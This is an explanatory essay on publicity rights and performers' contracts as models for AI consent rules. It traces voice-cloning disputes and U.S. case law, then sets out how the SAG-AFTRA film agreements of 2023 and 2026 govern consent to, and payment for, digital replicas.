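# Performers' Likeness Contracts and Publicity Rights as Models for AI Consent Rules

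## What rights do people have over their face and voice?

The right of publicity is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image, voice or likeness. In the United States it comes mostly from state law, and for most of its history it mattered mainly to athletes and entertainers whose pictures could be used to sell things. AI has widened its reach because software can now make a digital replica, a computer-made copy of an identifiable person's voice or likeness that shows them doing or saying something they did not perform. Since 2023, American performers' unions, state legislatures and courts have been writing rules on who must agree to such a copy, what the person earns from it and how long the permission lasts. The same questions are less settled for the text, pictures and sound used to train general AI models.

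In 2018 Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, recorded about 10,000 sentences for the Chinese Institute of Acoustics, a state-backed research body, to use in translations, as BBC News reported in *Actor sues TikTok for using her voice in viral tool*. In December 2020 TikTok released a text-to-speech feature that reads aloud whatever a user types over a video. Some time later Standing's children texted to ask whether she was the voice of TikTok, and she was. According to The Washington Post, she soon heard her voice narrating cat videos, praising McDonald's hamburgers and pitching investment tools she had never heard of. She had no contract with TikTok, and she says the contract she did have gave nobody the right to resell her voice. She sued TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, in 2021. They settled for an undisclosed sum, and TikTok switched to another voice.

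The case settled, so no court ruled on what she had lost. She sued for copyright infringement, according to Alnajar, who wrote about the case as a law student at Osgoode Hall in Toronto. Copyright is a slightly awkward fit, since it covers recordings and her complaint was about her voice.

Her case is also simpler than most, because often the actor did sign something. Remie Michelle Clarke, the Irish voice of Microsoft's search engine Bing, found her voice for sale under the name "Olivia" on a site called Revoicer, which cited a licence from Microsoft. Mike Cooper did a few minutes of voice-over work for a firm in 2016 and later found his voice in another company's library, probably because that company had bought the firm. He remembered a clause allowing use elsewhere, but told The Washington Post that he had "viewed the risk as extremely small."

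### How the right of publicity came about

In the United States, these rights trace back to Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait appeared in a flour company's advertisement without her consent. Spears's *The Case That Started It All* recounts her lawsuit, which New York's highest court rejected in 1902 by four votes to three, holding that the state's common law (law made by judges case by case) contained no right of privacy. Herrick's *A Historical Retrospective on New York's Right of Privacy Law* describes the outcry that followed. In 1903 the legislature passed the country's first privacy statute, which made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue. The legislature did not add voice to the list for civil suits until 1995. The 1903 rule was what people now call opt-in, meaning that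 permission has to come first, and it covered everyone, famous or not.

The right of privacy protected people's feelings, which they could not sell, so it did little for those who wanted to profit from their image. In *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, recognized a separate right that could be granted to a company. Haelan had signed baseball players to exclusive deals for the use of their photographs with its gum, and Topps, a rival, used some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy, so Haelan owned nothing that a competitor could take. Judge Jerome Frank, writing for the majority, held that a man also has a right in the "publicity value of his photograph" and can grant it exclusively. The company that holds the grant can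 then enforce it against a rival who knowingly uses the picture. Frank reasoned that ballplayers and actors want to be paid for exposure, and that an advertiser will pay little for a face that every competitor can use too. Judge Swan agreed only that Topps would be liable if it had induced players to break their contracts.

Haelan turned a personal grievance into a right that people can license. It is no longer good law in New York, according to the *New York* entry in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, an online guide by the law professor Jennifer Rothman. The state's top court decided in 1984 that New Yorkers have only the rights in the statute. By then the idea had spread to other states, along with its weakness, which is that people can sell the right on bad terms, or others can sell it for them. Rothman's Roadmap lists court rulings that allow an agent in New York to sign away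 a client's image rights for ever without the client knowing or agreeing.

Courts next had to decide whether free speech overrides the right of publicity. In 1972 Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, asked a television reporter not to film his act at an Ohio county fair. The reporter came back the next day, on his producer's instructions, and filmed all fifteen seconds of it for the eleven o'clock news. Ohio's top court accepted that Zacchini had a right of publicity but held that the Constitution protected the station. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977). The majority reasoned that showing the entire act threatened Zacchini's living, because people who can watch for free are less willing to pay, and that the prospect of payment gives performers a reason to develop an act. Under the ruling, states may exempt the press,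 but the First Amendment does not require them to.

The ruling is narrow. The majority added that a station that only reported on the act, with or without his picture, would have presented a very different case, and most publicity disputes concern a face or a name rather than a whole performance. The economic reasoning applies more widely than the holding. A voice clone (a digital replica of a voice that can speak words the person never recorded) competes with the original speaker about as directly as that broadcast competed with the fair.

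What has grown from these beginnings is a patchwork. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) found that a majority of states recognised the right by statute, by common law or both, while a few, Kansas and Maryland among them, had neither. The differences are large:

- In Indiana the right extends to gestures and mannerisms. Under California common law a federal court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over a robot in a blonde wig, with no use of her name or face.
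- Arizona's statute protects soldiers, and Texas's protects the dead.
- Twenty-seven states let the right outlive its owner, for 20 years in Virginia, 100 in Indiana, and in Tennessee for as long as someone keeps exploiting it.

People disagree about how much these rights protect someone who is not famous. Rothman notes that many states let anyone sue, not only people who earn a living from their identity. Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, told The Washington Post that even in California, where protection is comparatively strong, the voice must be distinct and belong to someone well known, which makes it hard for the average voice actor to qualify. They can both be right, because even where everyone has the right, it is far easier to prove that a synthetic voice copies a particular person when the public already knows how that person sounds.

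Fame helped the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda in Japan. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in that country, in a case Tsuda brought over a TikTok account with more than 200,000 subscribers. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*, reports that the account operator argued the videos were narrated by an AI voice that sounded like Tsuda's but was not his. The court held that the operator obviously intended to exploit the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice, and treated this as an infringement of publicity rights.

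### Copyright, privacy and union contracts

The right of publicity belongs to the person depicted, or to a licensee or heir, who can enforce it even against people with whom they have no contract. In many states, though, it covers only commercial uses.

Copyright covers a recording, and the copyright owner can act against anyone who copies it. That owner is frequently not the performer, because film and record contracts typically assign the copyright to the producer. "A voice is not copyrightable", a federal appeals court wrote in 1988, when the singer Bette Midler sued Ford over a soundalike. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, feeding copyrighted recordings into an AI system may infringe the rights in those recordings, but a replica of the voice alone does not. The title of *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025) indicates that a 2025 ruling in Lehrman v. Lovo, an American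 case over two actors' cloned voices, left mainly the publicity claims standing.

Privacy law lets any living person, famous or not, sue whoever violates their privacy. The branch most relevant to replicas is "false light", which applies when someone knowingly or recklessly gives the public a false picture of a person that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. False light fits pornographic deepfakes but offers much less protection against inoffensive uses, such as a replica of someone's voice in a hamburger advertisement. The right of publicity grew out of another branch, appropriation of name or likeness, and some courts still treat the two as the same.

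A collective bargaining agreement is a contract between a union and employers that sets minimum terms for a whole trade. The most relevant one here is between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP, which bargains for the studios. Union members ratified it in December 2023, with new provisions on AI replicas, and ratified a successor in June 2026. Such a contract can set procedures and fees that statutes mostly don't cover. But it gives performers rights only against the companies that signed it, so it could not have helped Standing against TikTok, which never hired her. Many voice actors do not belong to a union.

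### From recording to output

Where these rights bite depends on how the copying works. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide generative AI into a supply chain of eight stages, running from the original creative works to the finished output and the adjustments developers make afterwards. They wrote about text and images, but a voice passes through much the same chain, which reduces to five steps:

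1. A developer collects recordings, usually from many speakers, and stores them as audio files with matching text.
2. The developer trains a model. Training is an automatic process that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until it can turn written text into plausible speech.
3. Someone may supply a reference clip, a short recording of the person to copy.
4. A user types some words and the model generates audio.
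5. Somebody distributes the result, in an advertisement, on a railway platform, on TikTok.

*Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) distinguishes voice cloners from standard text-to-speech systems. A standard system speaks in a generic voice fixed during training, while a voice cloner takes a text and a sample of someone's speech and reads the text aloud in that person's voice.

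A voice-cloning model can copy a person's voice from a clip even if that person was not in its training data. The model has learned from many other people how voices vary, so it needs only enough of the new voice to place it among those variations. Engineers call this "zero-shot" cloning. The quality of the likeness presumably still depends on whether the training recordings included similar voices and accents.

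The amount of speech needed to clone a voice has fallen quickly. In 2022 Michigan Public ran an account by a reporter who had ordered a clone of her own voice. She read scripted lines for about an hour, and the supplier extracted 10 to 15 minutes of speech from them. A year later the head of the voice company Resemble AI cited a few minutes or even a few seconds, where older software had needed thousands of sentences. By August 2026 British campaigners put it at about three seconds, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). These figures come from vendors and campaigners, not controlled measurements, but they all show a decline.

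Being in the training data and being copied are therefore now separate matters. An actor who keeps every recording out of every training set can still have their voice cloned from a voicemail greeting. The thousands of people whose speech did train the model may never hear anything that resembles them.

### Where consent, compensation and withdrawal attach

Consent can attach at any of the five steps, and existing rights cover different ones. Contracts mostly fix it at the recording session, which is where Cooper gave his. Copyright bears on collecting and copying recordings for training. Training is also at issue in lawsuits by book narrators and others, who allege that Google and Meta used their voices to develop AI systems. Both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The right of publicity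 mostly applies at the last step, when somebody uses a recognisable person commercially. Consent is hard to secure for the reference clip, because anyone can upload one and only the company that runs the cloning tool is in a position to check for permission.

Compensation follows a similar pattern. A session fee pays for the recording. Clarke could charge $2,000 for thirty seconds, while a Revoicer subscription with hundreds of voices cost $27 a month, so nearly all the later value of her voice came from uses she wasn't paid for. Performers could instead be paid for each generated line or each broadcast, but that would require a count of those uses, which the company running the model holds.

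Withdrawal gets harder at each step back from the finished output to the original recordings. A willing operator can easily take down an output or retire a voice. TikTok dropped Standing's, and Revoicer promised to drop "Olivia", though Clarke suspected that other sites were still reselling it. But Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* reports that when Potter asked for the removal of an AI train announcer made from her voice, ScotRail had "no plans" to comply, and the supplier, ReadSpeaker, pointed to its contract with her. Deleting a stored reference clip stops a cloner only until somebody uploads another, and deleting the original recordings does not change the weights of a model already trained on them.

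## What consent does the film actors' agreement require?

By 2023 film actors were finding clauses like Mike Cooper's in their own paperwork. According to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, members asked the union about fine print that gave studios their "simulated likeness and voice", and background actors (extras) had found the same words on their day-work vouchers. The union called a strike on 13 July 2023, over streaming pay as well as AI. That day its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told reporters that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans for ever. The AMPTP denied this, saying its proposal let a company use a scan only in the film that had hired the actor, and required the actor's consent and a further payment for any other use. The strike lasted 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Voting Open*, a letter urging members to ratify the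 deal that ended it.

The film actors' agreement is SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023), which amends two older contracts, one for cinema and one for television, and has about seventeen pages on AI. The replica clauses took effect about three months after ratification. Until then, studios only had to "endeavor to comply" where practicable. Members ratified a four-year successor on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The 2026 agreement keeps the 2023 structure and amends particular points.

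Under both agreements the studio owns the replica. *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA bulletin for members, explains that an employer owns everything it creates from a performer's work on a film, including scans, and that the union bargained for conditions on how the employer may use them. The union compares this to residuals, the further payments a studio owes performers when a film it owns reaches a new market. The actor's consent therefore limits how the studio may use its own property, and nothing in the 2023 clauses gives the actor custody of the scan or the power to delete it.

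### Three kinds of replica

The consent a studio needs depends on whether it hired the person and how it made the copy. These are the 2023 rules, with the main 2026 changes marked.

| | Employment-based replica | Independently created replica | Background actor's replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it depicts | A performer working on the production | A recognisable performer, shown as a character, whom the production has not hired for that role | An extra working on the production |
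| Notice before creation | 48 hours, or at hiring if that is later | None | 48 hours, or at booking if that is later |
| Consent to creation | Yes, separately signed or initialled | None | Yes, separately signed or initialled |
| Consent to use in the same production | Yes, with a "reasonably specific description"; the studio may ask at hiring | Does not arise | Yes, on the same terms |
| Consent to use in another production | New signed consent, not at hiring, except for identified multi-film projects | Signed consent for each production | New consent, never at hiring |
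| Uses that need no consent | Work that stays substantially as scripted; post-production changes; dubbing (until the 2026 change takes effect) | Uses the First Amendment protects | Work that stays substantially as scripted; post-production changes; dubbing (until the 2026 change takes effect) |

The 2023 agreement defines an employment-based replica as one the studio makes digitally, in connection with a job under the agreement and with the performer's "physical participation", to show the performer in pictures or sound that he or she never performed. Studios usually make these by scanning the performer on set. An independently created replica doesn't require the performer's participation. A studio might build one from old footage or license one that the performer already owns.

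These definitions left a gap for a replica that a studio built from a film's own footage without ever scanning the actress. The replica was not independently created, because she had a job on the film, but it was unclear whether she had physically participated in making it. The union could answer that acting on camera is participation, and the wording of its 2024 bulletin gave that reading some support, since it described the performer as someone who "might be asked" to take part. But the union's earlier answers to members had described employment-based replicas as the ones made with the performer's participation, "such as through being scanned", and a studio's lawyer could have used that wording to argue that acting on camera was not enough.

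According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a replica that a studio makes from the picture's own photography, without a scan, still counts as employment-based and carries all the same protections. This short change is probably important, because if faces become as easy to copy as voices, the scanning session will no longer be the natural time to ask for consent. It is unclear how the 48 hours apply without a scan, since they are counted back from when the studio needs the performer's services to create the replica. Performers would then depend mostly on their right to consent to the replica's use.

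### Notice and consent before a scan

A producer must notify the performer at least 48 hours before the session, or at the time of hiring if the producer hires the performer later than that. The producer also needs the performer's consent to the session. The performer must sign or initial this consent separately, either beside a clause in the employment contract or on a separate document.

The consent must be "clear and conspicuous". The agreement does not define the phrase, and the union told members that it would rely on the general legal meaning, which requires wording that is reasonably understandable and calls attention to its subject. Capitals, bold type or a larger font would help, but the performer must also have the chance to sign for the consent separately.

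The union's bulletin tells members that the studio must get consent at least 48 hours before a scan, but the contract requires 48 hours' notice and sets no deadline for consent. Under that wording, an actor could hear about the scan on Monday and first see the consent form on Wednesday morning, when the scan is due and refusing is awkward.

Since 2026 a producer must also have an "articulable business reason" for seeking consent to a scan. This is presumably meant to stop studios from routinely scanning a whole cast in case the scans prove useful later. It is a weak check, though, because the Association of Talent Agents' summary notes that producers need not automatically disclose the reason when they hire someone. A performer or the union would have to ask, and the summary does not mention any duty to answer. A reason is also easy to find, since the producer of nearly any action film could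 say that the stunt shots may need fixing.

The same agreement lets producers use audition recordings, including tapes that actors film at home and send in, only for casting. To publish one, they need the performer's prior written consent, obtained at the time of use. Most people who audition don't get the part, so a studio may hold clear footage of many performers it has never employed. As written, the rule bars the studio from using that footage to build replicas.

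### Consent to use the replica

Under the 2023 agreement, a studio needs a performer's consent to a scan and a second consent to use the result to create pictures or sound that the performer did not record. The second consent must contain a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". Cooper's clause about use elsewhere would almost certainly fail that test, while "to show the character falling from the bridge in the final scene" would presumably pass. Many clauses could fall between these two, such as "in action sequences as required", and it is less clear whether they would pass.

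Members asked the union whether the word "reasonably" lets producers give vague descriptions. The union said no and was confident that an arbitrator would require a specific description, but it cited no decision to support this prediction. It advised anyone who gets a vague description to call the union, which is sensible and also implies that some descriptions will be disputed. A studio that later wants to use the replica in a way it did not describe must get new consent.

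The agreement is strictest about the use of replicas in other productions. A studio may not use an employment-based replica in another film, or "in any other field or medium", without the performer's consent and a separate negotiation over pay. The performer must consent in writing before the use, and the studio may not obtain that consent at the time of hiring.

There is one exception, for a project that the studio specifically identifies as part of a set, such as a trilogy. The studio can obtain consent for the later films when it first employs the performer, but only if it gives a reasonably specific description of the use in each of them. That consent lapses unless the studio also employs the performer on the later film, or the performer has died by the time that film goes into production. The union reads the exception as also covering television series, where the producer would have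 to identify each episode and describe the use in it. The exception does not apply to background actors.

For an independently created replica, the studio needs a signed consent with the same kind of description before "exploitation". The clause doesn't cover creation, so a studio could apparently build a replica of a well-known actor from old films and test it in a role before the actor knew, provided it got consent before exploiting the result. Under the 2026 agreement, an actor who consents will get at least a minimum rate, whereas the 2023 terms left pay to negotiation.

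### When the studio need not ask

The widest exception covers work that "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It applies to replicas of hired performers and extras, and to digital alteration of performances the studio has already recorded. It is evidently meant to let editors make changes such as removing a microphone from a shot without getting the actor's signature each time.

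The wording allows more than that if "and/or" makes the three words alternatives, as it seems to. A studio could then argue that it may turn a line the actress delivered coldly into a tender one without her consent, because the words are still as scripted. A bolder studio could argue that it may use a replica for a scripted scene she never shot, because the scene matches the script. The word "remains" weakens this second argument, since a scene that was never filmed cannot remain as scripted. But I would not expect every arbitrator to treat that as decisive, and both sides could also argue over what "substantially" means.

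Under the 2023 text, a studio could rewrite a scene after the shoot, alter the footage to match, and then cite the new script to justify the alteration. The 2026 agreement prevents this by limiting "scripted" to a script that the performer received on or before the last day he or she performed the scene. It leaves the phrase "performed and/or recorded" unchanged.

A second exception covers many post-production changes. Without the actor's consent, a studio may adjust cosmetics, wardrobe, noise, timing, continuity, pitch, tone and clarity. It may add effects or filters, and it may alter material to meet a broadcaster's stricter standards or to get a rating for a wider audience. The list also includes "an adjustment in dialogue or narration" and "other similar purposes". Studios may change dialogue to sell a film in a particular market, and the agreement gives the example of replacing lines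 about an airplane crash for in-flight screenings. These are all ordinary practices, but the dialogue exception is now a problem because a voice clone can supply a new line that the actor once had to come back to record.

Dubbing was the most significant exception. The 2023 agreement let a studio alter a performer's lips, face, body movements and voice to fit a foreign language without consent, so an actor could appear to speak fluent Japanese in what sounded like his own voice without knowing about it. The union defended the clause as a carryover from its older contracts, which did permit dubbing, but the older practice generally meant hiring another actor to speak the lines. The 2026 agreement requires consent before a studio uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, but only for productions that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film shot in 2025 therefore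 apparently stays under the old rule even if the studio dubs it in 2030.

The agreement's First Amendment exception covers independently created replicas but not replicas of people the production has hired. The production needs no consent where the Constitution would protect the use, and the agreement names comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody, docudramas, and historical or biographical works. The same exception applies to synthetic performers that have a recognisable actor's eyes or mouth. The union and the studios left whoever hears a dispute to decide which uses the Constitution protects, a question that had divided the Supreme Court in Zacchini's case.

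The definition of an independently created replica covers only a replica "performing in the role of a character" and excludes one that appears as the performer. Oddly, a replica of a dead film star playing that star in a biographical film would therefore fall outside the definition, and the studio would not need the exception. The family would have to rely on state law.

A footnote makes two smaller exceptions to the consent-to-use rules, both for customary studio uses of digital technology: feats that would seriously endanger a person's life or health, and scenes in which nobody could recognise the performer, such as when the character is masked. The background actors' clauses do not cover "tiling", a way of multiplying extras to fill out a crowd.

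### Enforcement

Any claim that a studio broke these rules must go to arbitration, a private hearing before a neutral decision-maker, under procedures already in the older agreements. The SAG-AFTRA agreement also limits remedies to "monetary damages," so an arbitrator can order the studio to pay but cannot order it to cut the scene, stop the release or destroy the replica.

Studios have reason to want actors' claims limited to money, because one supporting actor with a strong claim could otherwise hold up the release of a film that may have cost a hundred million dollars. But this means that once a studio has broken the consent rule, the actor can no longer refuse and is only entitled to compensation. If the scene is finished and a reshoot would be expensive, the studio may find it cheaper to pay the actor, and the 2023 replica clauses set no fixed penalty that would change that calculation.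 How far this weakens consent depends on how much arbitrators award.

The arbitration clause covers claims "for violation of this Section". A lawsuit under a state's publicity law is not obviously such a claim, so an actor may still be able to bring one. A studio would surely argue that the actor's signed consent, or the clause itself, bars the lawsuit.

An actor also has to find out that a replica has been used. Anyone can see a replica in a released film, but an extra may never know that his appears in the background of a scene. The union told members that it had talked for years with companies that offer to track replicas, many of which had no viable business model until recently. Its 2024 bulletin still reported only that the talks were continuing.

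Protection is less clear for older scans. The union told performers whose earlier contracts contained the "simulated likeness" language that it considered the language void, that no arbitrator had ruled on the question, and that the new provisions would apply "to any use going forward". The agreement's text is narrower. Its employment-based rules apply to performers hired under contracts signed after the effective date, and they define "use" as use of a replica made under the agreement's own procedure, so they do not cover an old scan. If the studio put the scan into a new film without hiring the actor, the actor could argue that it was an independently created replica, since that definition does not depend on when or how anyone made the copy. The studio would need the actor's consent if that argument succeeded.

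A replica can also lose the agreement's protections when it is sold, because the buyer may never have signed the agreement. In 2023 the union's position was that a company buying a bankrupt studio's assets would still need consent, though bankruptcy law might allow exceptions. Under the 2026 agreement, a studio that transfers a replica stays liable for the buyer's conduct unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer commits in writing to the same protections, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond to a proposed transfer and may not unreasonably withhold approval.

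The Association of Talent Agents also lists a new duty to keep replicas secure. Studios must limit access to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised copying. The 2023 agreement had no storage rule. Neither the seller's liability nor the security duty would apply to a stranger who stole a scan.

### Can an actor refuse?

When members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not consent to a replica, SAG-AFTRA replied, "The short answer is yes," explaining that producers may turn down anyone for any reason the law does not forbid. The 2023 clauses do not prevent this. They also do not bar a producer from dropping an actor who has signed and then refuses to be scanned, although other parts of the contract might make that expensive.

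The union replies that the alternative was worse. It told members that producers were already making scans a condition of the job and "they just were less open about it". Now an actor learns about the scan beforehand and can decide whether to take the job on those terms, instead of being surprised on set or consenting through fine print. I think this is right as far as it goes. Cooper knew about his clause but gave little weight to the risk, and a description of the intended use might have changed his mind.

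The value of notice depends on the actor's other options, even when all actors are equally well informed. A star can strike the clause out because the studio wants that particular actor. An actor with two offers can take the other one. An extra booked the night before gets notice at booking, and refusing means losing a day's pay to the next person on the list. SAG-AFTRA's published principles include a right "to consent to — or prohibit" the creation of a replica, but under the agreement, an actor who can't get the clause removed must give up the job to refuse.

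It is unclear whether the union could have got more. It told members that it had set out to limit the use of AI rather than ban it, and that federal labour law lets a union insist on bargaining only over wages, hours and working conditions. How far AI falls within those subjects is also unclear. A rule against refusing to hire people who decline a scan looks to me like a working condition, so labour law may not fully explain why the agreement lacks one. A simpler explanation is that studios did not want to give up the choice of whom to cast, and the union was also bargaining for other things.

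Performers face more pressure to consent at some stages than at others. At hiring, the studio can make the job offer depend on consent to the scan and to its use in that film, so a performer who refuses may lose the job. The studio is not allowed to ask at hiring for consent to use in any other film. By the time it can ask, the performer already has the first job and loses only the new fee by declining. This is the freest consent in the agreement, and it results from a rule about timing rather than any wording about voluntariness. The trilogy exception ties consent to the job again, which is probably why it requires the studio to employ the performer again. A performer might still worry about annoying a studio that could hire him next year, and a rule about timing can do little about that.

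The 2026 changes give performers better information and narrow the loopholes, but a studio that can state a reason for a scan can still make it a condition of hiring. Crabtree-Ireland said in 2026 that members felt more secure than in 2023 but still had "a very, very strong concern about AI", according to Newswav's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI*.

The agreements prohibit a few practices regardless of consent, mostly to protect people whose consent would mean least. A studio may not use replicas in place of the extras it must hire to fill the union's quota for a scene, or use an extra's replica to avoid hiring that extra, and neither rule makes an exception for an extra who agrees. Since 2026 a studio may not show a child's replica nude or in simulated sex, even with a parent's consent, and it may not use performers' fingerprints, palmprints or iris scans for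 purposes unrelated to the film, apart from security devices such as door locks.

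## How are performers paid when a replica does the work?

Under the 2023 agreement, once an actor has agreed to a replica, the producer estimates how many production days the actor would have needed to play the replica's scenes in person. The studio then pays for each of those days at the actor's own daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. SAG-AFTRA and the studios gave the example of an actor hired for one day whose replica finishes a role that used to need a weekly contract. The money counts as wages, so the studio also owes pension and health contributions on it.

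If the replica's scenes stay in the finished film, the actor receives residuals whenever performing those scenes in person would have earned them. Some formulas divide residuals among the cast by time worked or pay earned, and the replica's days and pay are added to the actor's own. Other formulas divide residuals by type of contract, and an actor who appears in an episode only as a replica gets one unit, the same as someone hired for the day.

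### Estimating days that nobody worked

The producer must make the estimate in good faith using "objective criteria". The agreement does not define these, though a shooting schedule or a count of script pages would be obvious candidates. Under the agreement, the producer may ignore some costs, including overtime, meal and rest periods, and the idle days between shooting days that a studio often has to pay for. An actress needed on Monday and Thursday might earn four days' pay in person, but she would earn two days' pay for her replica's work.

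The formula can also favour the actor, because it has no weekly discount. According to the AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026), the day rate is $1,283 from July 2026 to the end of June 2027, and the weekly minimum is $4,456. If an actor works one day on set at the minimum and a replica covers four more, then on a plain reading of the clause the studio owes five day rates, or $6,415, about 44% more than the weekly minimum. Booking the actor for the week would save on wages, but a day without shooting also saves on crew, sets and travel, which presumably cost far more than one supporting actor.

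An actor who doubts the estimate has little to check it against. The finished film shows how long the replica is on screen, but the actor would have to work out how long those scenes would have taken to shoot. The estimates may also get worse. In 2026 a line producer can still remember roughly how long a crowded restaurant scene takes to shoot, but if studios stop shooting such scenes with actors, fewer people will know.

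### Work that earns nothing extra

The studio owes nothing more when the replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed in person. The agreement's example is an actor whom the studio filmed in the front seat of a car and then digitally moved to the back seat. That seems fair, since the actor earned a day's pay for the scene.

The exception may extend well beyond the car. In Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations*, the entertainment lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto applied it to *An American Pickle*, a 2020 film in which Seth Rogen plays both a man and his great-grandson. If one of the two had been a replica appearing beside the real Rogen, she said, no additional payment would have been due. On that reading, a studio could get a second role without paying extra, provided the two characters always appear together. An actor could argue that playing the great-grandson does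 not mean having "performed" the older man's scene, but the clause does not mention roles.

The studio also owes nothing more if the actor's existing fee would have covered the work in person. A "major role" guest on a one-hour network drama, for instance, earns at least $11,290 an episode, which is eight days' pay at 110% of the day rate. If the guest works three days and a replica does the equivalent of another three, the total is still within the eight, so the guest would have earned no more for working all six days in person.

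The exclusion of "Schedule F" performers is harder to defend on that ground. These are actors whose fee for a production is high enough to exempt them from many of the union's daily and weekly rules. *Read Full SAG-AFTRA Deal Summary Released Ahead of Ratification Vote*, a repost of the union's summary of the 2023 deal, gives the thresholds as $80,000 for a film, $37,500 for half-hour television and $45,000 for longer programmes. The film agreement requires no extra pay for scanning these actors or for using their replicas in the production that hired them. Using a replica in a different film requires fresh consent and separate bargaining, but the agreement sets no minimum pay for that use either.

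The case for excluding Schedule F actors is that they have usually sold the whole job for one price and have agents who can ask for more. Aaron-Stelluto told Backstage that a studio has to pay Nicole Kidman whether it uses her or an AI version of her. That is true, but because of the fee she negotiated, not the day formula, and an actor paid $80,000 has less bargaining power. A flat fee used to buy only as much work as one person could do in the time. A replica removes that limit, so the studio can add scenes without paying more unless the actor's own contract caps the replica's scenes.

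### What extras earn

Under the agreement, producers pay for scanning as working time. A scan on a day when the performer is already working counts as part of that day. On a separate day, a principal performer gets a day's pay, or half a day's pay for a four-hour session that the producer scheduled to suit the performer. An extra with no other work that day also gets a day's pay, which is now $231 for a general background actor.

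The extra's replica can then appear in the background of the same film, and the 2023 clauses set no fee for that. Extras' main protection is the hiring quota. According to the payroll company GreenSlate's guide, *2026 SAG-AFTRA Basic & TV MOA* (2026), the quota covers the first 85 extras a day on a film and the first 26 on a television production. A film with a crowd of 300 could meet its quota with 85 people and fill the other places with replicas, as long as it did not use anybody's replica to avoid hiring that person. That condition is difficult to prove for an individual extra in a crowd.

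If an extra's replica plays a principal role, the studio owes the extra the principal performer's minimum for each estimated day of work, which is $1,283 instead of $231, plus residuals. To use the replica in another production, the studio must pay at least one background day rate.

### What changed in 2026

The 2023 agreement left pay for an independently created replica to bargaining, apart from requiring benefit contributions on the agreed amount. This gave studios an odd incentive to build new replicas instead of reusing scans. A studio that reused an actor's scan in a new film had to offer at least the day rate, while a studio that built a new replica of the same actor from old footage could offer a dollar. The actor could refuse, but an actor short of work might accept.

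According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary, the 2026 agreement sets the day rate as the minimum payment for an independently created replica. It also requires residuals if the replica gives a performance that would have earned them for a human actor. The summary does not specify whether the minimum applies to each day of work the replica replaces or to the use as a whole, so the example below shows both.

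Suppose a film shoots in the winter of 2026–27 and a replica does three days' worth of scenes, none of them shared with the real actor. These are the least the studio can pay at the current day rate:

| Whose replica it is | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day performer hired for the film | $3,849, plus residuals | $3,849, plus residuals |
| A Schedule F performer hired for the film | Nothing beyond the agreed fee | Nothing beyond the agreed fee |
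| An actor the film did not hire (independently created replica) | Whatever the actor can negotiate | $1,283 if one payment covers the use, $3,849 if the rate applies per day, plus residuals |

The ordinary performer's $3,849 comes on top of pay for any days on set. The studio also owes benefit contributions, which GreenSlate puts at 22% from September 2026, or about $847 on that amount.

The 2026 agreement also protects the union's ability to raise these rates. During a strike, a studio may not use a performer's replica if the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without that rule, studios could have used replicas to keep some productions going while the actors were on strike.

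### Advertisements

Some neighbouring contracts have adopted the film formula. The union's Network Code, which covers programmes such as talk shows and soap operas, took on the film agreement's replica definitions for performers hired from July 2024, under a memorandum with the broadcasters (SAG-AFTRA, 2024). In advertising, by contrast, an actor earns a session fee for making a commercial, use fees when it runs and holding fees while the advertiser keeps it available.

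The 2025 commercials contracts, which SAG-AFTRA negotiated with the advertising industry's Joint Policy Committee, set a higher minimum for a replica than for the actor in person. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) describes the minimum as 1.5 times the session fee, plus the normal use and holding fees, for each commercial that features a replica's performance. An undated rate guide, *SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Payment Structure*, gives the on-camera session fee as $855.20, so a replica would cost at least $1,282.80 before use and holding fees.

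The rule for commercials is simpler than the film rule and more generous to performers. Payment is per finished advertisement, so nobody has to estimate a shooting schedule, and the advertiser pays a surcharge for using a replica instead of the actor. The surcharge applies only to the session fee, so it matters less in a long campaign, where use fees make up more of the total. It may be too small to discourage replicas if the advertiser saves the cost of a studio day.

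Under the film agreement, if a studio uses a film replica in a medium covered by another SAG-AFTRA contract, that contract's minimum wages and residuals apply. A studio that put a film actor's scan in a car commercial would presumably owe the advertising rate rather than the rate for another day on the film.

### Video games

Video-game companies and the union took longer to agree. When SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced the commercials deal, its game performers had been on strike for more than nine months. Its president, Fran Drescher, blamed the strike on the employers' refusal to negotiate fair AI terms. Members ratified a new Interactive Media Agreement in July 2025.

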